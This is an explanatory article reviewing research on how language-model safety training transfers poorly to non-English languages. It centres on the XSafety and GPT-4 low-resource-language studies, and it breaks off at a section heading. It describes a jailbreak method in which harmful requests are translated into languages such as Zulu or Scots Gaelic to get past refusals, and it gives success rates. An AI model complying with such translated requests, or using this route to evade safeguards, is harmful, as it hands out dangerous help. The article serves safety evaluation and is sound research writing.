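# Why language model safety training weakens outside English, and who showed it

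## How safety training works and why the language of a request can matter

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta train their models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, mostly using examples in English. Starting in October 2023, research groups reported that models refuse less reliably when the same request is made in another language, especially one with little text online. The size of the gap depends partly on the model and partly on how researchers measure it.

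### From pretraining to refusal

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model learns whatever languages occur in that text, which is mostly English. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.7% of that model's pretraining text was English. German was the second most common language Meta could identify, at 0.17%, and another 8.4% of the text was unidentified, some of it computer code. An appendix to *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early multilingual safety study, lists 92.65% English for OpenAI's GPT-3 and estimates about 70% for Google's PaLM 2. Even a tenth of a percent of a web-sized collection is a great many pages, which is how a model trained mostly on English can answer questions in Japanese.

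A model fresh from pretraining continues text. It doesn't reliably answer questions, and it has no particular tendency to refuse them. The standard recipe for turning it into an assistant comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 40 contractors and three steps. First the contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and the model trained on these demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). Then they ranked several of the model's own responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. For a request $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, the training minimises

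$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. In the third step the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Some later studies use a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

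OpenAI did not yet use the recipe to teach refusal. The 2022 models mostly did what users asked, harmful or not. Meta's *Llama 2* describes the same method applied to safety. Annotators wrote requests meant to draw out unsafe responses, along with the response the model should give, and after a few thousand of these demonstrations Meta switched to RLHF. Annotators then picked the safest of several responses, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on their choices. During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever a request carried a safety tag or the response scored below 0.15 on safety. Declining a dangerous request therefore received a higher reward than complying. Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000, and the safety scores rose as the safety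 data grew. More safety data also led the model to refuse some harmless requests that contained alarming words.

Both stages lean towards English. More than 96% of OpenAI's fine-tuning data in 2022 was English. Meta's safety data was not purely English, because its annotators could choose a non-English language as one of their styles of attack. But *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) still describes safety datasets as heavily centred on English. It explains that native speakers willing to write such material are expensive and slow to recruit, and that language models often refuse to translate the English data.

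### Why English training might carry over

A model whose safety training is mostly in English may still refuse harmful requests in other languages. In 2022, the OpenAI team noticed that its models could follow instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in the fine-tuning data. The team did not measure this, and the models often answered in English even when the instruction was in another language. But it suggested that behaviour learned in one language can carry over to others, which researchers call cross-lingual generalization.

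A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it picks the next word. The usual explanation is that requests with the same meaning in different languages can produce similar activations. If a request in Indonesian and its English translation produce nearly the same activations halfway through the model, any change that English training makes to how the later layers treat those activations will also affect the Indonesian request, even if the training data contained no Indonesian.

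There is decent evidence that languages overlap in this way. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) split models' activations into separate features and found that the models used the same features for a grammatical concept across very different languages. Altering those features changed the models' behaviour in more than one language. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) trained four models from scratch and found the most sharing in the middle layers of all four, including one whose training text contained no added translations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that the later layers do more language-specific work, turning the shared content into words of a particular language.

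The sharing is uneven, though. According to the literature review in *I play of the cello* (2026), related languages share more with each other, and the common representation may lean towards English or whichever language dominates the training data. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that larger models tended to work in a separate region for each language, while smaller ones relied on the shared space. Accuracy fell as models left the shared space, though less so in larger models.

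*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) showed that applying DPO with only English examples also made models produce less toxic text in other languages. The researchers could predict how well this worked in a given language from how well the model matched sentences with their translations, as the shared-representation account would predict. However, their toxicity classifier covered only high- and medium-resource languages, and writing less toxic text is not quite the same skill as declining a request.

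The closer test is by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in versions whose refusals other developers had disabled, retrained each on 2,889 English examples of refusal, and tested them in twelve European languages. Averaged over those languages, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 59% to 2.5% in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 68% to 5.1% in the one with 70 billion. Most of the effect of the English training therefore carried over. In the larger model, the rate after retraining was about 1% in the six languages the researchers call high-resource, 9% in the six they call low-resource, and nearly 20% in Slovenian. This fits the finding that bigger models separate their languages more, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The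 carry-over may also look better here than it would elsewhere, because both models had been through Meta's own safety training before their refusals were disabled. The English examples may have revived an old behaviour more than they taught a new one.

### Mismatched generalization

Three months before the translation studies, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave a reason to expect safety training to weaken outside English. The paper examines why safety-trained models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. One of its two explanations is mismatched generalization, which occurs when "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied range of text than safety training does, so a model can acquire abilities on kinds of input for which it was never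 shown a refusal.

Their main example was an artificial text encoding, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had evidently learned to read in pretraining but which safety training had probably never covered. They listed translation as another member of the same family. They also noted earlier claims that safety training generalizes across languages, and advised caution about how far this extends. An encoding is a much stranger input than a sentence of Thai, so the result made a similar failure in other languages plausible but did not demonstrate it.

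Under this definition, the model must be able to process the input, and its safety training must fail to cover it. If a model can barely process a language, the first condition is not met, and a harmful request gets a nonsensical answer. Unsafe responses should therefore be most common in languages that the model processes well enough to give useful answers but not well enough to detect harmful requests, so the rate of harm need not rise steadily as text in a language becomes scarcer.

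Researchers disagree about whether better models will fix this on their own. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not, and could make the problem worse, because a bigger model gains abilities in new areas that safety training then has to cover. But a stronger model may also connect its languages better. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that general capability and strong English safety training both help, but expect them to help less in languages with extremely little data.

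### What counts as a low-resource language

"Resource" here refers to digital text and datasets, not the number of speakers. Bengali has about 285 million speakers but is still in the lowest band of one common scheme.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a test set called MultiJail and classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for language models. Languages with more than 1% of the archive are high-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese), those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai), and those below 0.1% are low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese).

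The older scheme comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), by Joshi, Santy and colleagues at Microsoft Research India. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much plain text and how many labelled datasets each had. Labelled datasets contain material that people have annotated for some task. The researchers measured plain text by counting Wikipedia pages and searched two standard catalogues for labelled datasets.

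| Class | Data available | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
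| 4 | Much plain text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Much of both | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Safety researchers usually combine these classes into three groups. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) treat classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high.

The two schemes disagree on several languages. Deng and colleagues label Arabic and Hindi medium-resource and Bengali low-resource, while Yong and colleagues label Arabic and Hindi high-resource and Bengali medium-resource. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish as low-resource, although it is in Joshi's class 4. Ivanova (2026) criticizes this inconsistency in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* Because one study's "low-resource languages" may fall into a different category in another study,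 it is safer to look at the languages by name.

Neither scheme describes the data a particular model trained on. Under the MultiJail cut-offs, English would be the only identified language in Llama 2's pretraining text to qualify as high-resource, and Korean, at 0.06%, would drop to low-resource.

### How researchers measure the gap

Nearly all the studies use the same method. The researchers translate a set of harmful English requests, by machine or with native speakers. They send each version to the model, usually with the randomness in its output switched off, and translate the responses back into English. Somebody then labels each response. Most studies use some version of the three labels from Wei and colleagues: unsafe (it goes along with the request), safe (typically a refusal), or invalid (it neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model did not understand).

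Errors can enter at each step. A bad translation may garble a request, which inflates the count of invalid responses, or soften it until a helpful answer does no harm. Labelling by hand is costly, so many researchers use a judge model, a language model instructed to sort the responses. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human labellers on 15 requests in 30 languages and got a high Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But the check covered only ChatGPT's responses, and in the main study GPT-4 also graded its own. Krasnodębska and colleagues used two classifiers, and a third model when the two disagreed.

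There are two ways to compute a rate from the labels. Let $U$, $S$ and $I$ be the numbers of unsafe, safe and invalid responses.

$$\text{unsafe rate over all responses} = \frac{U}{U+S+I}$$

$$\text{unsafe rate over understood responses} = \frac{U}{U+S}$$

The first is what most studies report and what "unsafe rate" means without further comment. The cross-lingual safety gap is this rate in a given language minus the same rate in English. When invalid responses are rare, the two formulas nearly agree. Here is an invented case of 100 requests per language in which they do not:

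| | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid | Rate over all | Rate over understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 98 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Language A | 12 | 84 | 4 | 12% | 12.5% |
| Language B | 8 | 12 | 80 | 8% | 40% |

Across all responses, the model gives harmful answers less often in B than in A. Among responses where it understood the request, it gives them more than three times as often in B. The first figure better measures how often a harmful request gets a harmful answer today. The second shows more directly whether refusal carried over to B, and gives some indication of what might happen if the model's command of B improved while its safety training stayed the same. But the second figure rests on only 20 responses, and the requests a model understands in a weak language may not be typical.

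Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety tuning, and found 57% of its responses unsafe in English and 23% in Bengali. The Bengali rate was lower because 75% of the Bengali responses were invalid. Among valid responses, 60% were unsafe in English and 93% in Bengali.

The second formula also depends on how a study distinguishes safe responses from invalid ones. Yong and colleagues count it as a refusal when the model replies that it does not understand the language. Under a stricter definition, which requires the model to recognise the harm and decline, such a reply is invalid. This choice does not affect the rate over all responses, but it can substantially change the rate over understood responses. If 40 of the 80 invalid responses in language B were replies of this kind, relabelling them as refusals would cut that rate from 40% to 13%, with no change in the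 model.

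## XSafety, a Chinese safety test translated into ten languages

XSafety, one of the multilingual safety tests published in October 2023, began as a test written entirely in Chinese. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed the original to compare the safety of Chinese chatbots with that of OpenAI's models.

### The Tsinghua test

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, sorted safety problems into 14 types. Eight are topics, such as insults, discrimination, crime, and physical and mental health. They called the other six instruction attacks, meaning types of instruction they considered harder for a model to handle safely. They paid crowd workers to write prompts likely to draw an unsafe response, and doubled the pay when a prompt drew one. The group collected nearly 8,900 prompts and made about a quarter public.

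They sent these prompts to 15 models and had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, label each response as safe or unsafe. They chose it over ChatGPT because ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge material that looked harmful. ChatGPT came first on the public leaderboard with 98.4 out of 100, ahead of the Chinese model ChatGLM with 96.9.

Hand-written prompts are expensive, so the group also had GPT-3.5 write new ones, showing it three human examples at a time. They released 100,000 of these prompts, along with GPT-3.5's responses, as thu-coai's *Safety-Prompts*. The library covers 13 of the 14 types, because the group withheld sensitive topics, which is largely political. Its dataset page gives an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter the material.

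### Building the ten-language version

Wenxuan Wang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent AI Lab built XSafety from those 13 types and described it in *All Languages Matter*. They wanted source material that covered many kinds of safety problem, had a licence allowing changes, and was unlikely to be in the training data of the models under test. The last condition ruled out the best-known American test sets, from OpenAI and Anthropic, because developers may well have trained their models on them. If a model has already learned to refuse a test item, its refusal is weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

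Some of the Tsinghua prompts made sense only in China, such as one about migrants in the Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou areas. The team checked the prompts by hand, removed those tied to Chinese places or culture, and kept 200 of each type. For a fourteenth type, they took 200 items from an English multiple-choice quiz about physical safety that other researchers had published in 2022. That makes 2,800 items per language and 28,000 across English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese and German.

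GPT-3.5 almost certainly wrote some of these items, because Sun and colleagues collected only 162 hand-written prompts for one of the 13 types, and XSafety contains 200 of that type. This matters a little because the ChatGPT that the team went on to test was a version of GPT-3.5. Prompts that a model wrote may be easier or harder for it than prompts written by people, and nobody has checked which.

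Google Translate produced the first draft in each language, and professional translators then corrected the drafts in two rounds. The first version of the paper says proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 translated items. Since 13 of the 14 types were originally in Chinese, most of the English items are also translations.

To check that the translations were consistent, the team computed a diversity score for the words, word pairs and word triples in each language:

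$$D = -\sum_{n} P_n \log P_n$$

Here $P_n$ is the share of the text that a given word (or pair, or triple) makes up, so the score is high when a text uses many different words. The scores were close for most of the languages, with Japanese and Bengali somewhat lower. This test is weak because a consistent mistranslation would pass, although it would catch a translator who rendered the same Chinese term in five different ways.

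Translation also leaves out things that a test written by native speakers would include. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out that broad tests of this kind treat Bengali as a single written language, while people online often write it in Latin letters or mix it with English. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a test in 12 languages, adds culturally adapted items and items that originated in each language to its translated ones.

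### What the four models did

The team gave the test to ChatGPT (the June 2023 version), Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety tuning. They machine-translated each response into English and asked ChatGPT to judge, yes or no, whether the response was safe on the issue being tested. Only the multiple-choice quiz needed no judge, because it has an answer key.

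"Unsafe rate" therefore covers more here than the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. Many of the prompts ask for nothing harmful, and the safe response to them is a sensible reply, not a refusal. On the quiz, a wrong answer counts as unsafe even if the model lacked the knowledge. XSafety also has no label for invalid responses.

The table gives the unsafe rates in percent and each language's share of GPT-3's pretraining text. OpenAI has not published the pretraining mixture for ChatGPT, so the team used that of its predecessor. Llama 2 Chat did not support Arabic or Bengali.

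| Language | Share of GPT-3's text | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.65 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| French | 1.82 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| German | 1.47 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| Russian | 0.19 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Japanese | 0.11 | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Chinese | 0.10 | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
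| Arabic | 0.03 | 9.2 | 17.4 | – | 56.6 |
| Hindi | 0.01 | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Bengali | under 0.005 | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |
| Average without English | | 15.9 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 |

Every model gave unsafe responses more often in every other language than in English. ChatGPT had the widest relative gap, with unsafe responses rising from 1.0% in English to an average of 15.9% in the other languages and 37.4% in Bengali. With 2,800 items per language, that is about 28 unsafe responses in English and over 1,000 in Bengali. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but a systematic error in the translation or the judging could.

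In English, PaLM 2 gave unsafe responses ten times as often as ChatGPT. Averaged over the other languages, its rate was only slightly higher than ChatGPT's, and in Hindi and Bengali it was lower. The team attributes this to OpenAI having put more work into safety, mostly in English, with much of the benefit not carrying over to other languages. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues had described.

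XSafety's least reliable figure is the 81.6% unsafe rate it reports for Vicuna in Bengali. Its judge could only label a response safe or unsafe, and it seems to have labeled quite a few garbled replies unsafe. Deng and colleagues, who used different prompts and had a separate label for invalid responses, put most of Vicuna's Bengali responses under that label.

### Widely spoken, rarely written on the web

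XSafety's languages are among the most widely spoken in the world, but most of them are scarce in pretraining data. In GPT-3's training text, only English, French and German each made up more than 1%, and the other seven XSafety languages together made up 1.22%. There was about 150 times as much German as Hindi, although far more people speak Hindi.

Pretraining text depends on what people publish on the open web. A language with hundreds of millions of speakers can still be scarce there if they do much of their online writing in English, or on messaging apps that crawlers can't reach. Software that sorts pages by language may also miss Bengali written in Latin letters. Developers then decide what to keep and in what proportions. The team estimated that PaLM 2's pretraining text was 0.16% Bengali, more than thirty times GPT-3's share, which may be part of the reason PaLM 2 did better than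 ChatGPT in Bengali.

The team concluded that the most unsafe languages are generally the ones with the least pretraining data. Vicuna clearly fits this pattern, with unsafe rates that jump in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The pattern is much weaker for ChatGPT. Arabic has a tiny share of GPT-3's training text but one of ChatGPT's lowest unsafe rates, while French and German have the largest shares outside English and middling rates. Across the nine non-English languages, the rank correlation between scarcity of text and ChatGPT's unsafe rate is only 0.3, and it falls to zero without Bengali. Scarcity may well matter for ChatGPT, but this table doesn't establish a steady relationship. GPT-3's mix of languages may also be a poor guide to ChatGPT's.

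### How far to trust the judge

ChatGPT judged all the responses, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favor. In the first version of the paper, human reviewers checked 50 responses from two issue types and found that 94% of ChatGPT's labels were correct. In a later, larger check, 88.5% of its labels matched the human ones. Agreement was about the same for ChatGPT's own responses (89.3%) and Llama 2 Chat's (88.2%).

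Those percentages sound reassuring, but agreement is easy to achieve when nearly everything is safe. The human labellers found 7.7% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe. A judge that labelled every response safe, without reading any, would therefore have matched them 92.3% of the time, which is better than ChatGPT managed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. ChatGPT flagged 9.3% of its own responses, so the agreement to expect by chance, $p_e$, and the resulting kappa are

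$$p_e = 0.093 \times 0.077 + 0.907 \times 0.923 \approx 0.844, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.893 - 0.844}{1 - 0.844} \approx 0.31$$

That is poor. The same calculation gives about 0.71, which is decent, for Llama 2 Chat, which gave many more unsafe responses. Both values are rough, partly because the figures for ChatGPT in English can't all be exactly right. The judge flagged 2.0% of those responses and the people flagged 2.3%, so they could disagree on at most 4.3%, but the reported disagreement is 5.2%.

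Newer judge models have the same problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they often gave matching labels across languages, but in one category of harm this was mostly because one label was so common. Results were better in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), where two people each checked GPT-5.2's labels on responses in ten languages, and the kappas were 0.80 and 0.83.

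Fortunately, an unsafe rate can be about right even when many individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors in the two directions roughly cancel. The human re-count shows how nearly they did. It covered English and seven other languages. The figures are unsafe rates in percent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Model and labeller | English | Average of the seven others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
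| ChatGPT, labelled by ChatGPT | 2.0 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| ChatGPT, labelled by people | 2.3 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, labelled by ChatGPT | 14.0 | 29.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, labelled by people | 16.0 | 31.2 | 15.2 |

ChatGPT labeled more of its own answers unsafe than people did, and slightly fewer of Llama 2 Chat's. With human labels, the gap between English and other languages was about a quarter smaller for ChatGPT and unchanged for Llama 2 Chat. This supports the direction of XSafety's main result but leaves the exact size of ChatGPT's gap uncertain. The human re-count left out Arabic and Bengali, so the study's most striking number, ChatGPT's 37.4% unsafe rate in Bengali, relies on machine labels alone.

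Sun and colleagues estimated that about 1.6% of GPT-3.5's responses to their Chinese library were unsafe, while XSafety puts ChatGPT's rate in Chinese at 8.1%. This gap is another reason to be careful about absolute rates. The two tests share only some items and used different judges.

The team tried Claude 3 and Gemini as judges, but Claude 3 labelled 85.1% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe and Gemini 44.8%, so they stayed with ChatGPT. Their checking was still more thorough than that of some other studies. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how multilingual studies establish that their judge models are reliable, and describes one that covered English and Arabic but supported its method only with tests in English.

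Claude 3 and Gemini were also tested on a small part of XSafety, covering four issue types in four languages. Claude 3's unsafe rate was 6.2% in English and between 15.5% and 18.5% in Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Gemini's was 8.6% in English and between 13.5% and 15.3% in the other three. On the same test, *Soteria* (2025) reports nearly equal unsafe rates for a later model, Llama 3.1, with 12% in English, 12% in Hindi and 13% in Bengali. The paper measured these rates before applying its method, which adjusts parameters for each language to make models safer.

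Llama 3.1 may still refuse harmful requests less reliably in some of the three languages than in others. On a test of plainly harmful requests, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English but gave eight unsafe responses in Bengali. XSafety includes many prompts that a model is not supposed to refuse, so its average could easily hide a gap in refusals. The English rate of 12% also suggests that something other than failed refusals is driving the result.

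### Asking the model to think in English

The team also tried to narrow the gap without retraining the model. They added a sentence to ChatGPT's instructions asking it to think in English and then respond in the original language. They reasoned that if ChatGPT had learned to respond safely in English, this might help it apply that training to a request in Russian or Hindi. In the version of *All Languages Matter* published in a conference volume in August 2024, the instruction cut the rate of unsafe responses in languages other than English from 16.8% to 9.7% on three issue types.

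The first version, from October 2023, has more detail and a less flattering result. It covers six issue types in four languages and compares several instructions. These are the average unsafe rates in percent:

| Added instruction | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| Think in English, respond in the original language | 5.8 | 10.0 | 17.9 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
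| Think in the original language, respond in English | 8.5 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Answer safely, with the type of issue named | 8.3 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

Prompting ChatGPT to think in English cut the rate of unsafe responses by two thirds in Russian but did not change it in Hindi. The team suspected that the effect depends on how well ChatGPT translates between English and the other language. This makes sense, because if the model can't reliably translate a Hindi request into English, safety training tied to the English meaning won't help. The Russian result suggests that the model could already respond safely, but that the Russian wording had failed to trigger that ability.

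In Hindi, the rate of unsafe responses fell by almost half when ChatGPT responded in English. The team took this as evidence that safety training also takes effect while the model is writing its response, so the language it writes in matters as well as the language it reads. Translation errors may explain part of the drop, because English responses did not have to go through Google Translate before the judge read them, and a bad translation can make a harmless reply look unsafe. Responding in English is not a practical remedy, because people who ask questions in Hindi generally want responses in Hindi.

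The best instruction told ChatGPT to answer safely and named the type of safety issue, without mentioning English. A real service would not know the type of issue in advance, but a bare request to answer safely still brought the rate down to 11.8%, further than thinking in English did. So some of the improvement probably comes from alerting the model that safety is at stake, in any language. The team had expected that combining a safety reminder with thinking in English would work better than either alone. The combination brought the rate to 11.5%, behind the best safety reminder, and the team reported that its hypothesis was wrong. On the other three models, the added instructions made little difference.

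The ChatGPT of 2023 also had no separate reasoning stage, so it is hard to say what "think in English" made it do. The team noticed that its responses under this instruction resembled its English refusals, down to the opening apology. Reasoning models allow a more direct test because they write out a chain of thought before they respond. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) forced four open reasoning models to reason in a chosen language by writing the first words of the reasoning for them. They used 2,000 prompts that had set off OpenAI's moderation filter, translated into seven languages. In six of the seven, reasoning in English rather than the language of the prompt made an average difference of no more than one percentage point.

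The exception was Russian, where the rate of unsafe responses was 11.5% with English reasoning and 16.1% with Russian reasoning. The instruction had also helped ChatGPT most in Russian, but the models are so different that this may be a coincidence. In two of the models, English reasoning made responses slightly less safe in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish. By default, the larger models already reasoned mostly in English whatever the language of the prompt, so the 2023 remedy would change little for them.

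## Brown University's test of GPT-4 in twelve languages

A second study from October 2023, by Yong and colleagues at Brown University, differed from XSafety in using only requests that a model should refuse. They machine-translated 520 such requests into twelve languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English originals, but it complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second counts four attempts per request. OpenAI has since retired the model.

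### The requests, the model and the labels

The requests came from AdvBench, a public list that other researchers had generated with a language model earlier in 2023. The Brown team put each one through Google Translate, sent it to GPT-4, and translated the response back into English the same way. Based on Joshi and colleagues' classes, the team picked four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani), four medium-resource languages (Bengali, Thai, Hebrew and Ukrainian) and four high-resource languages (Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Italian). Including the English baseline, the test produced 6,760 responses. All came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which the team chose because it was among the safest of OpenAI's stable releases.

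People labelled the responses, so the study avoids the problems XSafety had with its judge model. They labelled a response as compliance if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one step that would bring the user closer to it. They labelled it a refusal if GPT-4 recognised the harm and declined, tried to talk the user out of it, or replied that it didn't understand the language. They labelled the rest unclear because those responses were nonsense, misread the request, or discussed the harmful subject without giving the user anything to act on.

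The printed examples illustrate the labels. GPT-4 refused one request in Guarani with its stock apology, in English. It refused a Scots Gaelic request in the same language, citing the values of Google and other technology companies, even though OpenAI made GPT-4. In one response labeled unclear, GPT-4 said in Spanish that the text it had received was a phrase in Guarani, a language of Paraguay.

### What the 79% counts

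The 79% is the share of requests with which GPT-4 complied in at least one of four languages. The unsafe rates for the individual languages were 53.08% in Zulu, 43.08% in Scots Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani, an average of 35%. Yong and colleagues had in mind an adaptive adversary who tries several languages and keeps whichever one works, and the combined rate is the right measure of that threat. It should not be compared with the English figure, because each English request had only one try.

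Combining raises a rate by a predictable amount. If success in one language told you nothing about success in another, the chance that a request fails everywhere would be the product of the four failure rates, and the combined rate would be

$$1 - (1-0.5308)(1-0.4308)(1-0.2885)(1-0.1596) \approx 0.84$$

The observed 79% is a little lower than it would be if success in each language were independent. Of the 520 requests, 109 failed in all four languages, compared with about 83 expected under independence, so some requests were harder to get through whatever the language. If the same requests had succeeded in every language, the combined rate would have been no higher than Zulu's 53%. The observed rate is much closer to the independent case, so which language worked for a given request was largely a matter of luck.

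The same arithmetic applies to the other groups. All figures are percentages, rounded:

| Group | Each language's unsafe rate | Average | Any of the four | Any of the four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53, Scots Gaelic 43, Hmong 29, Guarani 16 | 35 | 79 | 84 |
| Medium-resource | Bengali 13, Thai 10, Hebrew 7, Ukrainian 2 | 8 | 22 | 29 |
| High-resource | Hindi 7, Arabic 3, Chinese 3, Italian 1 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
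| English | 1 | 1 | one try only | – |

The column of averages gives the like-for-like comparison, with success rates of about 35% for low-resource languages, 8% for medium, 3% for high and 1% for English. With 520 requests, chance could move Zulu's rate by about four points either way, far too little to matter. Combining the languages in each group doesn't create the gap either, since four independent tries at the English rate would get through with only about 4% of requests. Combining even shrinks the ratio between groups, because a rate can't pass 100%. The low-resource average is eleven times the high-resource one, while the combined rate is only seven times as high.

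A combined rate also depends on how many languages go into it. Ten languages with Bengali's 13% rate would combine to about 75% if their results were independent. The 79% is therefore not comparable with a combined rate from a study that used a different number of languages, or with another study's rate for a single language.

Retellings can easily lose this distinction. The trade site Tech.co reported that the method got past ChatGPT's filters 79% of the time and contrasted this with the 99% of English requests that the model blocked. Yong's plain-language summary, from February 2024, mentions a success rate of nearly 80% in its opening without saying that reaching that rate takes several languages, though it later gives a rate of nearly half for a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

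The paper's abstract also describes the 79% as on par with or better than the strongest jailbreaks then known. The team ran four English-language jailbreaks for comparison, and the best got a harmful answer to 56% of requests in one try. Zulu alone did about as well, at 53%. The claim to have done better depends on combining four languages, and nobody combined the four English methods in the same way.

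The boundaries between the groups are also somewhat doubtful. GPT-4 complied more often in Hindi, a high-resource language, than in Ukrainian, a mid-resource one. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, and moving it there would lower that group's average compliance rate from 35% to 31%. None of this changes the overall result that refusal held up fairly well in eight of the twelve languages and broke down in four.

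### Responses that neither helped nor refused

In those four languages GPT-4 often produced neither help nor a refusal. Unclear responses made up 30% of the total in Zulu and about two thirds in Hmong and Guarani. In the other eight languages they never made up more than 6%. The two ways of computing a rate therefore differ mainly in the low-resource languages:

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Unsafe rate over understood responses |
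|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| Hmong | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 64.3 |

Leaving out the unclear responses changes how the languages rank by unsafe rate. Hmong moves from third to first, because GPT-4 refused only 24 of the 520 Hmong requests. Guarani's unsafe rate is close to Bengali's over all responses (16% against 13%) but far higher without the unclear ones (47% against 14%). GPT-4 seems to have given few unsafe responses in Guarani mostly because it knew little Guarani.

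An average of 64% among understood responses suggests that safety training had mostly failed to reach these languages. That average calls for some caution because the Hmong figure rests on 174 of 520 responses, and because "understood" is a loose label. Some responses labeled unclear were ones in which GPT-4 evidently understood the subject and did not refuse, but offered nothing usable. Counting those as failures to refuse would make the refusals look even weaker, while counting "I don't understand this language" as a refusal makes them look stronger.

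### How much help the responses gave

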